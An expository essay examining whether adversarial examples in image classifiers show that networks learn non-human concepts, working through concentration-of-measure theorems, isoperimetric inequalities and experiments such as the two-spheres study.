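# High-dimensional geometry as a reply to the argument that adversarial examples reveal non-human concepts

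## The inference to different concepts and the geometric reply

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier, which labeled the original correctly, gets it wrong, although people still see the same thing. Researchers have studied such inputs mostly in image classifiers, which name what a picture shows. Some people conclude from them that a classifier that labels nearly every photograph of a cat correctly has still not learned the human concept of a cat. A reply from high-dimensional geometry holds that such errors are unavoidable in spaces with very many dimensions, and that even a classifier with right or nearly right concepts would make them.

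### Pictures as points

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, called the input space. Every possible picture of that size is a point in this space, and most of these points are pictures of static. A classifier assigns a label to each point and so divides the space into regions, one for each label.

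People's judgments can be described in the same way, by a human labelling function that assigns to every possible input the label people would give it. This function is the standard of correctness. It is an idealisation, since people disagree about some pictures and would have no opinion about the static. The error region is the set of inputs on which the classifier's label differs from the human label, and the classifier's error rate is the probability that an input drawn at random from the data falls in that region.

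Whether a change to an image is small depends on how its size is measured. The l2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The l-infinity norm, or max norm, is the largest change in any single value. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every one of the 150,528 values changes by 1/255, one step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. The l-infinity size of the change is then about 0.004 and its l2 size about 1.5. By comparison, an all-black and an all-white picture are 388 apart in l2 distance, and two photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, are typically about 130 apart. An l2 limit of 1.5 would also allow two of the values to change from fully dark to fully bright, which would exceed an l-infinity limit of 0.004.

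In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) altered a picture of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google. For each pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, the number that training reduces. They then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the loss. On the network's internal scale, that is about the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. According to KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019), GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look identical to a human viewer.

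Goodfellow and colleagues used linear classifiers to explain how tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If each of n values moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,528 values and ε = 1/255, the total shifts by about 590 times the average weight, though no single value changes visibly. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, typically shifting the total by only about 1.5 times the average weight if the weights have similar magnitudes. So a classifier can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail when given a much fainter change computed to mislead it.

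### From mislabelled neighbours to different concepts

The concept-divergence argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Near almost every natural input lies another input that people label the same way and the network labels differently.
2. A system that had the human concept would not label such neighbours differently.
3. So the network's concept differs from the human one.

The claim about neighbours is well supported for ordinary, undefended networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues then measured how often a single fast attack succeeds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed each pixel value to move by 0.25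 on a scale from 0 to 1. This change is visible, but people still read the digits easily because they are nearly pure black and white. A simple linear-type classifier then got 99.9% of the test digits wrong. A more elaborate network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A slower attack may succeed where a fast one fails, so these figures probably understate how vulnerable the networks are. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported single, nearly imperceptible patterns that make a network misclassify most natural images to which they are added, with no new computation for each image. Theoretical work on the subject continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

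The premise about human concepts has much less measurement to support it. It assumes that anyone who knows what a panda is will still see a panda when the pixels change by an invisible amount. Goodfellow and colleagues relied on something like it when they wrote that even classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that works well on naturally occurring data but fails at points that the data would almost never include.

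The argument has since become common in discussions of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. In an April 2024 essay, the writer Zack Davis illustrated the worry with a bird classifier that may have learned a strangely shaped set of images, one that excludes many obvious birds and includes many obvious non-birds. Davis did not end up endorsing the worry. He was impressed by an experiment in which networks trained to resist small perturbations were vulnerable only to larger ones, which also changed what human subjects reported seeing. He tentatively concluded that adversarial examples come mostly from high-dimensional geometry and from fine pixel patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse, and that better training could remove these examples.

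The computer scientist Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, was less reassured. He thought adversarial examples suggested that machine-learning systems do not by default learn what their makers want them to learn. One reason was that the systems put too much weight on pixel-level detail, which points to a different inductive bias (the built-in preference among rules that fit the training data). Another was that they answer confidently when fine detail points to one label and overall shape to another, although they should be uncertain. Another commenter objected that the preference for detail fades as networks grow, and the discussion turned to a very large network that follows shape over texture 87% of the time when the two conflict, compared with 96% for people. Dai suspected that its designers had deliberately worked towards that benchmark, in which case the result would be little evidence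 of the effect of scale alone.

Stanislav Fort, a machine-learning researcher, explicitly compared computer vision with alignment in August 2024. People use a vision function effortlessly but cannot write it down, and computer vision tries to convey it to a machine through labelled examples. Alignment has to convey human values by similarly crude means. The human and machine functions agree remarkably well on ordinary test images, and even on very noisy ones, but they disagree on adversarial images. Fort put most weight on the fact that attacks transfer between networks. If someone alters a picture of a cat until one network labels it a car, other networks will often label it a car too, while people still see a cat. He took this as a sign that machines and people approach vision in fundamentally different ways.

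Fort also appeals to high-dimensional geometry. He observes that failures in such spaces can be so rare that random sampling never finds one, yet so numerous that a deliberate search finds one near any input. He uses this to explain why ordinary tests miss the mismatch, not to discount it. He also defends the premise about human concepts. Some researchers suspect that an attacker with complete access to a human brain could compute perturbations that fool people just as badly, but Fort thinks that no such perturbations exist in general. He acknowledges one piece of contrary evidence, that adversarial images have some effect on people who see them for only about 40 to 60 milliseconds. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that the images in one experiment with time-limited viewers were confusing enough for "I do not know" to be a plausible answer,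 which makes it a rather weak parallel to the panda.

These writers do not all draw the same conclusion. Any classifier that makes even one error differs from the human labelling function at that point, so it is unsurprising that the network's concept differs from the human one somewhere. The geometric reply is meant to undercut the stronger claim that the difference is pervasive, or that it lies in what the network has picked out as a cat.

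### The geometric reply

The reply grants that mislabelled neighbours are everywhere. It denies that a system with the human concept would be free of them.

1. In a space with enough dimensions, every classifier, or at least every classifier with a small error rate above zero, has adversarial examples near most inputs.
2. So a classifier with correct, or nearly correct, concepts would have them too.
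3. An observation that one should expect equally on both hypotheses favours neither, so adversarial examples are no evidence of different concepts.

Theorems support only premise 1. Several groups published them in 2018, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, for inputs with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and, in the work of Diochnos and colleagues, for uniformly random strings of bits. Diochnos and colleagues warn that the bounds proved so far do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices. Few authors go on to assert premises 2 and 3 in print, and the full reply is mostly a reconstruction. Davis comes fairly close to it, but he treats geometry as only one cause among others and expects training to overcome the problem.

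The geometric reply differs from the linear explanation given by Goodfellow and colleagues, although both depend on high dimension. They attributed adversarial examples to classifiers behaving too linearly, and they regarded the vulnerability as a repairable flaw. They pointed out that a deep network can at least represent a function that resists small perturbations. When they trained their digit network on adversarial examples, its error rate under the quick attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise left it at 86% or more. The 2018 theorems, by contrast, hold regardless of how the classifier works internally.

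Premise 2 follows less directly from premise 1 than it seems to. Premise 1 has two versions, and if the true one covers only classifiers that make some errors, it implies nothing about a classifier that makes none. A defender of the reply must then either show that the stronger version holds or settle for concepts that are nearly right.

Premise 3 is an ordinary principle of evidence. The odds that the network's concepts differ from human ones, after the observation, equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability if the concepts differ to its probability if they match. If the starting odds are three to one in favour of different concepts, and adversarial examples were certain to appear either way, the ratio is one and the odds stay at three to one. If adversarial examples were certain with different concepts but had only a one-in-ten chance of appearing with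 matching ones, the odds would rise to thirty to one. The ratio therefore depends on how one describes the observation. "There is some mislabelled input in the neighbourhood" may be equally likely on both hypotheses while "there is one at an l2 distance of 1.5, and other networks mislabel it in the same way" is not.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of "the classifier errs" in the literature. Let h be the classifier, c the human labelling function, x the original input and x′ the changed one. Suppose x is a handwritten 9 that both people and the classifier label as a 9. An attacker rubs out the top of the loop to make x′, which both label as a 4.

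- Under the error-region definition, the attack succeeds if the classifier labels the new input wrongly, h(x′) ≠ c(x′). Here it fails, because 4 is the right answer.
- Under the changed-prediction definition, it succeeds if the classifier's label differs from the one it gave before, h(x′) ≠ h(x). Here it succeeds, because the output went from 9 to 4.
- Under the corrupted-instance definition, it succeeds if the classifier's label differs from the true label of the original input, h(x′) ≠ c(x). Here it succeeds again, because the original was a 9.

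All three definitions agree on the panda. They always agree when the classifier labels the original correctly and people give the original and the changed input the same label. Experimenters who keep their perturbations invisible can usually assume that both conditions hold. Many papers, including that of Szegedy and colleagues, use the changed-prediction definition, which does not require asking people about the new image.

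Those conditions may fail in a theorem about all classifiers and all inputs, and the definitions can then give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues show this with rules that answer "yes" only if every bit in a chosen set is 1. Suppose the true rule checks 5 bits, the learned rule checks 100, and the inputs are random strings. To change the learned rule's answer, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average, since about half of the 100 are 0 and all must become 1. The learned rule therefore looks very robust under the changed-prediction definition. But to make it wrong, the attacker only has to set the true rule's 5 bits to 1, so that the right answer becomes "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no". Under the error-region definition, their bound is at most 6 flips on average. They recommend the error-region definition as the default because it alone guarantees that the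 classifier has made a mistake.

Premise 2 of the geometric reply concerns a classifier for which h and c are the same function, or almost the same. Whether such a classifier can have any adversarial examples depends on which of the three inequalities they must satisfy.

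## Concentration of measure and isoperimetric inequalities

The theorems behind premise 1 of the geometric reply go back to the old question of which shape encloses a given area with the shortest boundary. The answer is the circle. In three dimensions, the ball encloses a given volume with the smallest surface area, and the same is true in any number of dimensions. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, remark that this result, the isoperimetric inequality, is intuitive but famously difficult to prove.

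Surface area is hard to define in more abstract spaces, so Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, prefers an equivalent statement that avoids it. The ε-expansion of a set A, written A_ε, contains every point within distance ε of some point of A. Among all bodies of a given volume, the ball has the smallest ε-expansion. When ε is tiny, the expansion adds a volume of roughly ε times the surface area, which recovers the statement about surface area. In this form, an isoperimetric inequality uses ε and the size of a set to give a minimum size for its expansion, whatever the set's shape.

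Talagrand is interested in large expansions. He says they look dull at first because human intuition, which works in up to three dimensions, "lamely fails" in many. When a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions grows to radius 1.01, its volume is multiplied by 1.01ⁿ. For n = 3, that is an increase of about 3%. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, it is a factor of about 19 trillion. Any other body of the same volume grows by at least as much when it expands by the same distance in every direction.

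A set's probability cannot exceed 1, so a set that starts with a sizeable share of the space cannot grow 19 trillion-fold. Its expansion soon covers nearly the whole space instead.

### The sphere

The simplest example is the unit sphere in n dimensions, which consists of all points at distance 1 from the centre. The measure of a set on the sphere is the fraction of the surface it covers, or equivalently the probability that a point chosen uniformly at random lands in it. The distance between two points on the sphere is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface.

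The French mathematician Paul Lévy proved that if a set covers at least half of the sphere, its ε-expansion covers at least as much as the ε-expansion of a half-sphere. The half-sphere is the worst case because its edge is as short as possible. If we cut the same area into scattered patches, there is more edge, and the expansion gains more. The expanded half-sphere in turn covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

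of the sphere, where exp(x) means e to the power x. Shafahi and colleagues take this bound from a 1986 book by Vitali Milman and Gideon Schechtman. Talagrand's version has n − 2 in place of n − 1, which makes almost no difference when n is large.

Let ε be 0.1, or a little under six degrees. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the area of a band depends only on its height, so the expanded half-sphere covers exactly (1 + sin 0.1)/2 of the surface, about 55%. The formula gives a lower bound of only 38% here, but it becomes useful when n is large. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the expanded half-sphere misses at most about 1.2% of the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions it misses at most about 1.3 parts in 10 million, and the exact share is about nine times smaller.

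This happens because a typical coordinate is small. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate has size about 1/√n. In 3,072 dimensions that is 0.018. If we call the first coordinate "height", the half-sphere is everything at or below height zero, and its edge is the equator. A point lies outside the expanded half-sphere only if its height exceeds sin 0.1, or about 0.0998, which is 5.5 times the typical size. Heights follow a bell curve very closely, so values that large are extremely rare. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies in a thin band around the equator. The choice of the first coordinate was arbitrary, so the same holds for any other equator.

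### The concentration function and small sets

To measure the same effect in other spaces, Talagrand expands each set of measure at least 1/2 by ε and considers the share of the space left outside. He defines the concentration function α(ε) as the supremum of these shares, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. On the sphere, α(ε) is at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2). Concentration of measure means that α(ε) becomes extremely small even when ε is small by the standards of the space. *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024), a survey of his work, credits Milman with popularising the idea in the 1970s as a phenomenon worth studying for its own sake.

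The same fact can be stated for functions. Suppose a quantity f varies over the space by no more than 1 per unit of distance, and let M be its median. The points where f is at most M make up at least half of the space. If we expand that set by ε, f can rise to at most M + ε, so f is no higher than M + ε on all but a share α(ε) of the space. Applying the same argument to the points where f is at least M shows that f is within ε of its median on all but 2α(ε) of the space. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, any such f is very nearly constant, within 0.1 of its median at all but about 2.7 points in 10 million.

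The definition of α covers only sets that fill at least half of the space. When a classifier has a low error rate, the set of misclassified inputs is much smaller, so the theorems need one more step. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, describe this step in words as expanding the small set until it fills half of the space, then expanding it again. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use a precise version with two distances, b₁ and b₂, from a textbook by Michel Ledoux.

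**Claim.** If A has measure greater than α(b₁), then its b₁-expansion has measure greater than 1/2, and its (b₁ + b₂)-expansion has measure at least 1 − α(b₂).

**Proof.** Suppose the b₁-expansion of A had measure 1/2 or less. Let B be everything outside it, so that B has measure at least 1/2. By the definition of α, the b₁-expansion of B misses at most α(b₁) of the space. But every point of B is more than b₁ away from every point of A, so the b₁-expansion of B misses all of A. The measure of A is then at most α(b₁), which contradicts the assumption that it is greater than α(b₁). So the b₁-expansion of A has measure greater than 1/2. Expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂) of the space, and every point reached is within b₁ + b₂ of A.

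The first step requires only a small expansion. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, α(0.052) is just under 1%, so a set that covers 1% of the sphere covers more than half of it after an expansion of 0.052. After a further 0.1, it misses at most 1.3 parts in 10 million. For a set that covers only one part in a million, the first step rises to 0.094. The required expansion grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of 1/measure. It is small because so little of the sphere lies near the north pole that a cap centered there must extend to within 0.042 of the equator before it holds even 1% of the sphere.

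The claim, however, applies only to sets whose measure exceeds α(b₁), so it implies nothing about a set of measure zero.

### Gaussian points, the cube and independent coordinates

Suppose now that each of a point's n coordinates is drawn independently from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among sets of equal measure, half-spaces grow least when expanded. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a single bell-curve value falls below a. If a set has measure Φ(a), its ε-expansion has measure at least Φ(a + ε). Shafahi and colleagues credit the first proof to Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson in 1974. A set of measure 1/2 has a = 0, so expanding it by 3 raises its measure to at least 99.87%. A set of measure 1% has a = −2.33, so expanding it by 5 raises its measure to at least about 99.6%.

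This inequality does not depend on the number of dimensions, but typical distances grow with that number. In n dimensions, a typical Gaussian point is about √n from the centre, and two such points are about √(2n) apart, which is 78 when n is 3,072. An expansion of 3 therefore remains just as effective as n grows, while becoming smaller relative to these distances.

The unit cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, is closer to the space of images. Unfortunately no single family of shapes plays the part of the half-sphere there. Shafahi and colleagues note that the slowest-growing shape, if there is one, depends on both the volume and ε. They get around this by borrowing from the Gaussian case. If we apply Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian point, the result is a uniformly random point of the cube. The steepest slope of Φ is 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so the map shrinks all distances to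 0.4 of their former size or less. An expansion of ε in the cube therefore takes in at least as much as an expansion of √(2π) · ε, about 2.5ε, in Gaussian space. A set of volume Φ(a) must grow to at least Φ(a + √(2π) · ε), and it follows that α(ε) is at most exp(−πε²). (One simplified formula in the paper by Shafahi and colleagues has 2π in this exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify it as a typo, and the proof in the paper's own appendix does give π.)

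Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by one step moves it an l2 distance of about 1.5. With ε = 1.5, any set that fills half of the cube comes within ε of all but about one point in 10,000, although two random points in the cube are typically 158 apart. These figures apply to random points rather than to photographs.

For the last case we can drop geometry in the ordinary sense. Let a point be any list of N independent random items, such as coin flips, letters or pixel values, and let the distance between two lists be the number of places where they differ. This is the Hamming distance. Talagrand proves that for any set A with probability P(A), the probability that a random list differs from every member of A in at least k places is at most

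(1/P(A)) · exp(−k²/N).

The items can have any distributions, and these can differ from item to item. With 10,000 items and a set of probability 1/2, the share of lists that are 400 or more changes away from the set is at most about 2 in 10 million. The formula also covers small sets, since the factor 1/P(A) accounts for their size. For a set of probability 1%, the bound rises to about 1 in 90,000.

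The proof is by induction on N. When the list gains an item, we can get from it to A in two ways. We can keep the new item and consider only the members of A that share it, or we can replace the item, which adds one change, and choose among all members of A. Talagrand shows that taking the better of the two limits the average of an exponential of the distance, and the bound follows. Inequalities of this kind for Hamming distance were already known when he wrote, and the result usually called Talagrand's inequality is a stronger one that measures distance in a subtler way. Proofs like this one never identify the set that grows least. Mahloujifar and colleagues stress that concentration can hold, and be proved, where no exact isoperimetric inequality is known, though with somewhat worse constants.

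### Probability spread out relative to distance

The four spaces measure distance on very different scales, so we compare the inequalities by measuring each expansion relative to the distance between two typical random points. The inequalities give the following figures for 3,072 dimensions.

| Space | Typical distance between two random points | Expansion that takes any set from 50% to at least 99.9% | Expansion as a share of typical distance |
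|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere | 1.57 | 0.065 | 4% |
| Gaussian points | 78 | 3.1 | 4% |
| Unit cube, l2 distance | 22.6 | 1.24 | 5.5% |
| Random bits, Hamming distance | 1,536 | 153 | 10% |

The last figure in every row falls in proportion to 1/√n. With 49 times as many dimensions (150,528), it would be about one-seventh as large.

In all four, the probability is spread out relative to the distance in use, with no large piece set apart from the rest. High dimension alone does not guarantee concentration. Suppose half of the probability sits in one tiny ball and half in another, ten units away. If A is the first ball, its expansion by ε = 9 still has measure 1/2 in any number of dimensions. The choice of distance also matters. In the cube, let A be all the points whose first coordinate is at most 1/2. Expanding A by 0.1 raises its measure to 60% in any number of dimensions, under both the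 max norm and the l2 norm. But 0.1 is a tenth of the greatest possible distance under the max norm, while under the l2 norm it is a tiny fraction of the greatest distance, √n, when n is large.

Mahloujifar and colleagues think that "natural" spaces are more likely than not to show concentration, and they list several others that do, including the set of all orderings of n objects. Their examples are spaces that a mathematician would call natural. They leave it to future work to determine whether images also show concentration.

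The literature on adversarial examples uses the word "concentrated" in two nearly opposite senses. For Mahloujifar and colleagues, a space is concentrated if most of its points are close to any set of measure at least 1/2. For Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, a distribution is concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume, at most C · exp(−nε) for some constant C. The uniform distribution on the cube is concentrated only in the first sense. A distribution split evenly between two tiny balls that are far apart can be concentrated only in the second, and a distribution on a single tiny ball can be concentrated in both. Pal and colleagues can therefore write, without contradiction, that results based on measure concentration need a distribution that is "not concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues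 avoid the confusion by calling distributions of the second kind "localized".

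## Why a small error region lies near almost every input

An isoperimetric inequality can be applied to a classifier by taking its error region as the set to expand. If the classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong in a space where measure concentrates, expanding that 1% by a small distance covers nearly the whole space. Nearly every input therefore has a misclassified input close to it, which is an adversarial example in the error-region sense.

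### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this effect on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point is on, where the spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3 (the value 1.3 was chosen arbitrarily). The simple rule of measuring the distance from the centre takes the place of human judgment. Any classifier whose boundary runs entirely between the two spheres makes no errors.

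A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

A deliberate search did find some. It starts from a random point on the inner sphere and takes small steps that increase the network's loss. After each step it rescales the point to length 1, which puts it back on the sphere, and it stops at the first error. The right answer never changes along the way, so every success is a real mistake by the network. (Pushing the point outward by 0.3 would achieve nothing, because it would then be on the outer sphere and "outer" would be correct.)

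The mean distance to the nearest error found was 0.18. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The true mean distance may be smaller, since the search does not always find the nearest error.

Two-dimensional slices through the centre help to explain how 20 million tests could miss these errors. Each slice meets the two spheres in two circles. On a random slice, the network's boundary ran between the circles, but on a slice through two of the worst errors the search found, the network mislabelled the entire outer circle. Such slices make up an extremely small part of the space.

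The authors repeated the training in 10 to 100 dimensions, in steps of 10. Below 100 dimensions, the networks reached a point where the search found no errors from any of its 100 starting points, although a failed search does not prove that none exist. In 100 dimensions, the mean distance settled at about 0.7, compared with 0.18 in 500.

### How the error rate limits the distance

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that applies to every classifier on this task. Let p be the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, at least 1/2 and less than 1. The average distance from a random inner point to the nearest error is then at most of order

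Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share p of its values below.

The proof starts from an isoperimetric theorem of Tadeusz Figiel, Joram Lindenstrauss and Vitali Milman. Among all error regions of a given size, a cap around one pole has the greatest average distance from points on the sphere. Heights on the sphere have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so a cap that holds a share 1 − p of the sphere begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. A typical point is only about that far from the cap.

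For n = 500, √n is about 22.4. An error rate of 1% gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million gives 5.20/22.4, or about 0.23. The next table applies the same approximation to other cases.

| Error rate | Greatest average distance, 500 dimensions | 5,000 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.006 |
| One in 10 million | 0.23 | 0.074 | 0.013 |
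| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.024 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000, from 1% to one in 10 million, only a little more than doubles the distance. The measured 0.18 is below the ceiling of 0.23. The real ceiling for that network could be higher, because the tests show only that its error rate is probably below about one in 10 million.

The ceiling is only an upper limit on the average distance to an error, so the authors also measured that distance in trained networks. They used three architectures: the two-layer network, a much simpler one and an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. They trained each architecture four times on each of five amounts of data, which gave 60 networks. At many stages of training, they compared the error rate with the average distance to an error. In all the networks this distance was close to the ceiling, so the errors were about as far away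 as errors of that total size can be. The comparison covers only networks that still made enough errors to count in a million random samples.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on this task are not a special class of error. Most misclassified points are also very close to correctly classified ones. If the errors form a cap covering 1% of the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the average misclassified point is only about 0.015 inside the cap's edge.

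### Right answers from wrong coefficients

The simpler network has a boundary that the authors could write down exactly. It has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it labels a point z "inner" if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

and "outer" if the sum is greater than 1. The boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squeezed along each axis. The network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. If one coefficient is greater than 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere along that axis. If one is less than 0.59, the ellipsoid bulges out past the outer sphere.

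With unlimited fresh training points, the network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no adversarial examples. With a fixed set of one million points, it again made no errors in 20 million random tests, and the authors estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range. A figure in the same paper gives an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹ and 394 wrong coefficients for a network trained on a million points. The authors do not explain the difference, which may come from separate training runs.

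A network can be this accurate with so many wrong coefficients because the mistakes average out. Suppose 250 coefficients are 0.5 and the other 250 are 1.1, so that all of them are wrong. A random inner point has about half of its squared length in each group, which makes the sum about 0.8, safely below 1. For a random outer point the sum is about 1.35, safely above 1. The paper's bell-curve approximation gives an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁸ on the inner sphere and less on the outer one, though estimates so far out in the tail are rough and no one could check them by sampling. An attacker can defeat the averaging by shifting a typical inner point's length towards the second group, which produces an error after a distance of only about 0.36.

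In another run, the network started with 500 correct coefficients and was trained further. The average loss went down, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. Training rewards confidence on typical points, and the network can gain confidence there while some of its coefficients drift out of range.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may also be able to reach impressive accuracy in many ways that "do not involve a human level understanding of task at hand". They illustrate this with a classifier that uses only some of a point's coordinates. In 2,000 dimensions, it could leave out 62% of them and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

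This example does not fit the geometric reply very well. Adversarial examples appeared in the network that had learned the wrong coefficient for most directions, but not in the one with the right coefficients. A defender of the reply might count the wrong rule as nearly correct because it disagrees with the right one on about one in 10²⁰ inputs. Whether that is close enough depends on what it means to have a concept, which the theorem does not settle.

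### Beyond the sphere

The argument does not depend much on the sphere. Mahloujifar and colleagues define adversarial risk at distance b as the share of inputs that have an error within b, which is the measure of the expanded error region. The result about expanding small sets then applies directly. They give explicit figures for normal Lévy families, sequences of spaces in which the concentration function satisfies

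α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n),

where k₁ and k₂ do not depend on the dimension n. If a classifier on such a space has error rate e, all but a share γ of inputs lie within b of an error as soon as b is greater than

(√ln(k₁/e) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂n).

(The printed theorem puts both logarithms under one square root, but its proof adds two distances, which gives the formula above.) If a classifier on the sphere in 500 dimensions has an error rate of 1%, at least 99% of points lie within 0.26 of an error. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the distance is 0.38. These distances are larger than those in the table partly because they cover 99% of points rather than the average point.

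In the formula, the distance shrinks towards zero as n grows unless the error rate falls exponentially with n. On the sphere, an error rate of exp(−n/10) keeps the first of the two terms at about 0.45 in any dimension. For n = 500 that rate is 2 × 10⁻²², not far from the estimate for the ellipsoid network. For a picture with 150,528 values it is about 10⁻⁶⁵³⁷. If pictures were spread out like points on a sphere, any classifier with a realistic error rate above zero would therefore be vulnerable.

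The proof doesn't use the fact that the set consists of errors, so it shows that any set of the same measure lies just as close to nearly every input. Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the theorem to whole training sets, measuring distance by the number of replaced examples. If a deterministic learning method has a 1% chance of producing a bad classifier from 10,000 random examples, someone who sees the training set can raise that chance to 99% by replacing about 300 of the examples with other correctly labelled ones.

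These theorems show that nearby errors exist, but an attacker also has to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that do this for inputs made of independent parts. Their running time grows only polynomially with the number of parts, provided that the initial error rate does not shrink faster than polynomially.

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) replaced the list of particular spaces with a general condition on how the inputs of each class are distributed. When probability is moved around to turn a class's distribution into any other, the average squared distance moved under the best plan must be at most 2σ² times the relative entropy of the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. Bell-curve distributions satisfy this condition, as do uniform distributions on spheres and the outputs of a smooth generator fed with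 bell-curve noise. Dohmatob calls σ the natural noise level. For a bell curve with equal spread in all directions, it is the standard deviation of each coordinate.

Under this condition, robust accuracy on a class with error rate e begins to collapse at a distance of at most

σ · √(2 ln(1/e)).

At twice that distance, robust accuracy is no higher than e. For an error rate of 1%, the two distances are about 3.0σ and 6.1σ. The bound also applies to the two spheres, where σ is about 1/√n, but its constants are looser there. At 1% error in 500 dimensions, it gives an average distance of at most 0.19, compared with 0.10 from the exact worst shape.

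Dohmatob also claims that changing every coordinate by about 1/√n of these distances is enough, but this is false for some classifiers. One counterexample is a classifier that errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, on inputs whose coordinates are independent standard normal values. Its error rate is 1%. Reaching an error requires raising the first coordinate by 2.33 on average, regardless of the number of dimensions. The corollary for the max norm therefore fails here, while the theorem for ordinary distance is unaffected. The smaller figure may still be realistic for networks that spread their weight over many pixels.

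Dohmatob tested the max-norm version on a network that classified 98% of MNIST digits correctly. As the permitted change per pixel grew, robust accuracy fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. He took this as a sign that real data might behave as his theory predicts, but said the idea needed much more extensive experiments. The sharp drop is rather weak evidence, since something other than concentration could make a network this fragile.

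### The assumption that some errors exist

None of these bounds covers a perfect classifier, because it has no error region to expand. Dohmatob's theorem requires accuracy below 1, although his abstract says "any classifier". His threshold distance grows to infinity as the error rate goes to zero.

Later summaries sometimes omit this condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say the two-spheres result shows that adversarial examples exist "even for an optimal classifier", but the original paper includes a counterexample, the ellipsoid network with 500 correct coefficients. The same group does state the condition correctly when discussing the error-region definition in general, which they say makes sense only for classifiers that are not ideal.

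These theorems support the geometric reply only under two conditions. If inputs are spread out in the required way, and the classifier's error rate is above zero and not exponentially small, then errors lie near almost every input. For someone who already knows that both conditions hold, finding an adversarial example adds no evidence about the classifier's concepts, because one was bound to exist. The error rate itself may still be evidence about them. Gilmer and colleagues say their theorem reduces the question of why models are vulnerable to the question of why they make a small number of errors.

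### From random noise to adversarial examples in image classifiers

Real pictures do not lie evenly on a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues showed with MNIST that the sphere's bound does not apply to them. They found the direction in which the digits vary most and marked off the region beyond a point along it, chosen so that the region held 1% of the digits. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59, whereas an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Although the marked region is not the error region of any trained network, it shows that a 1% error rate does not by itself mean that errors must be close to most digits, and that the network's errors could in principle have been much farther away.

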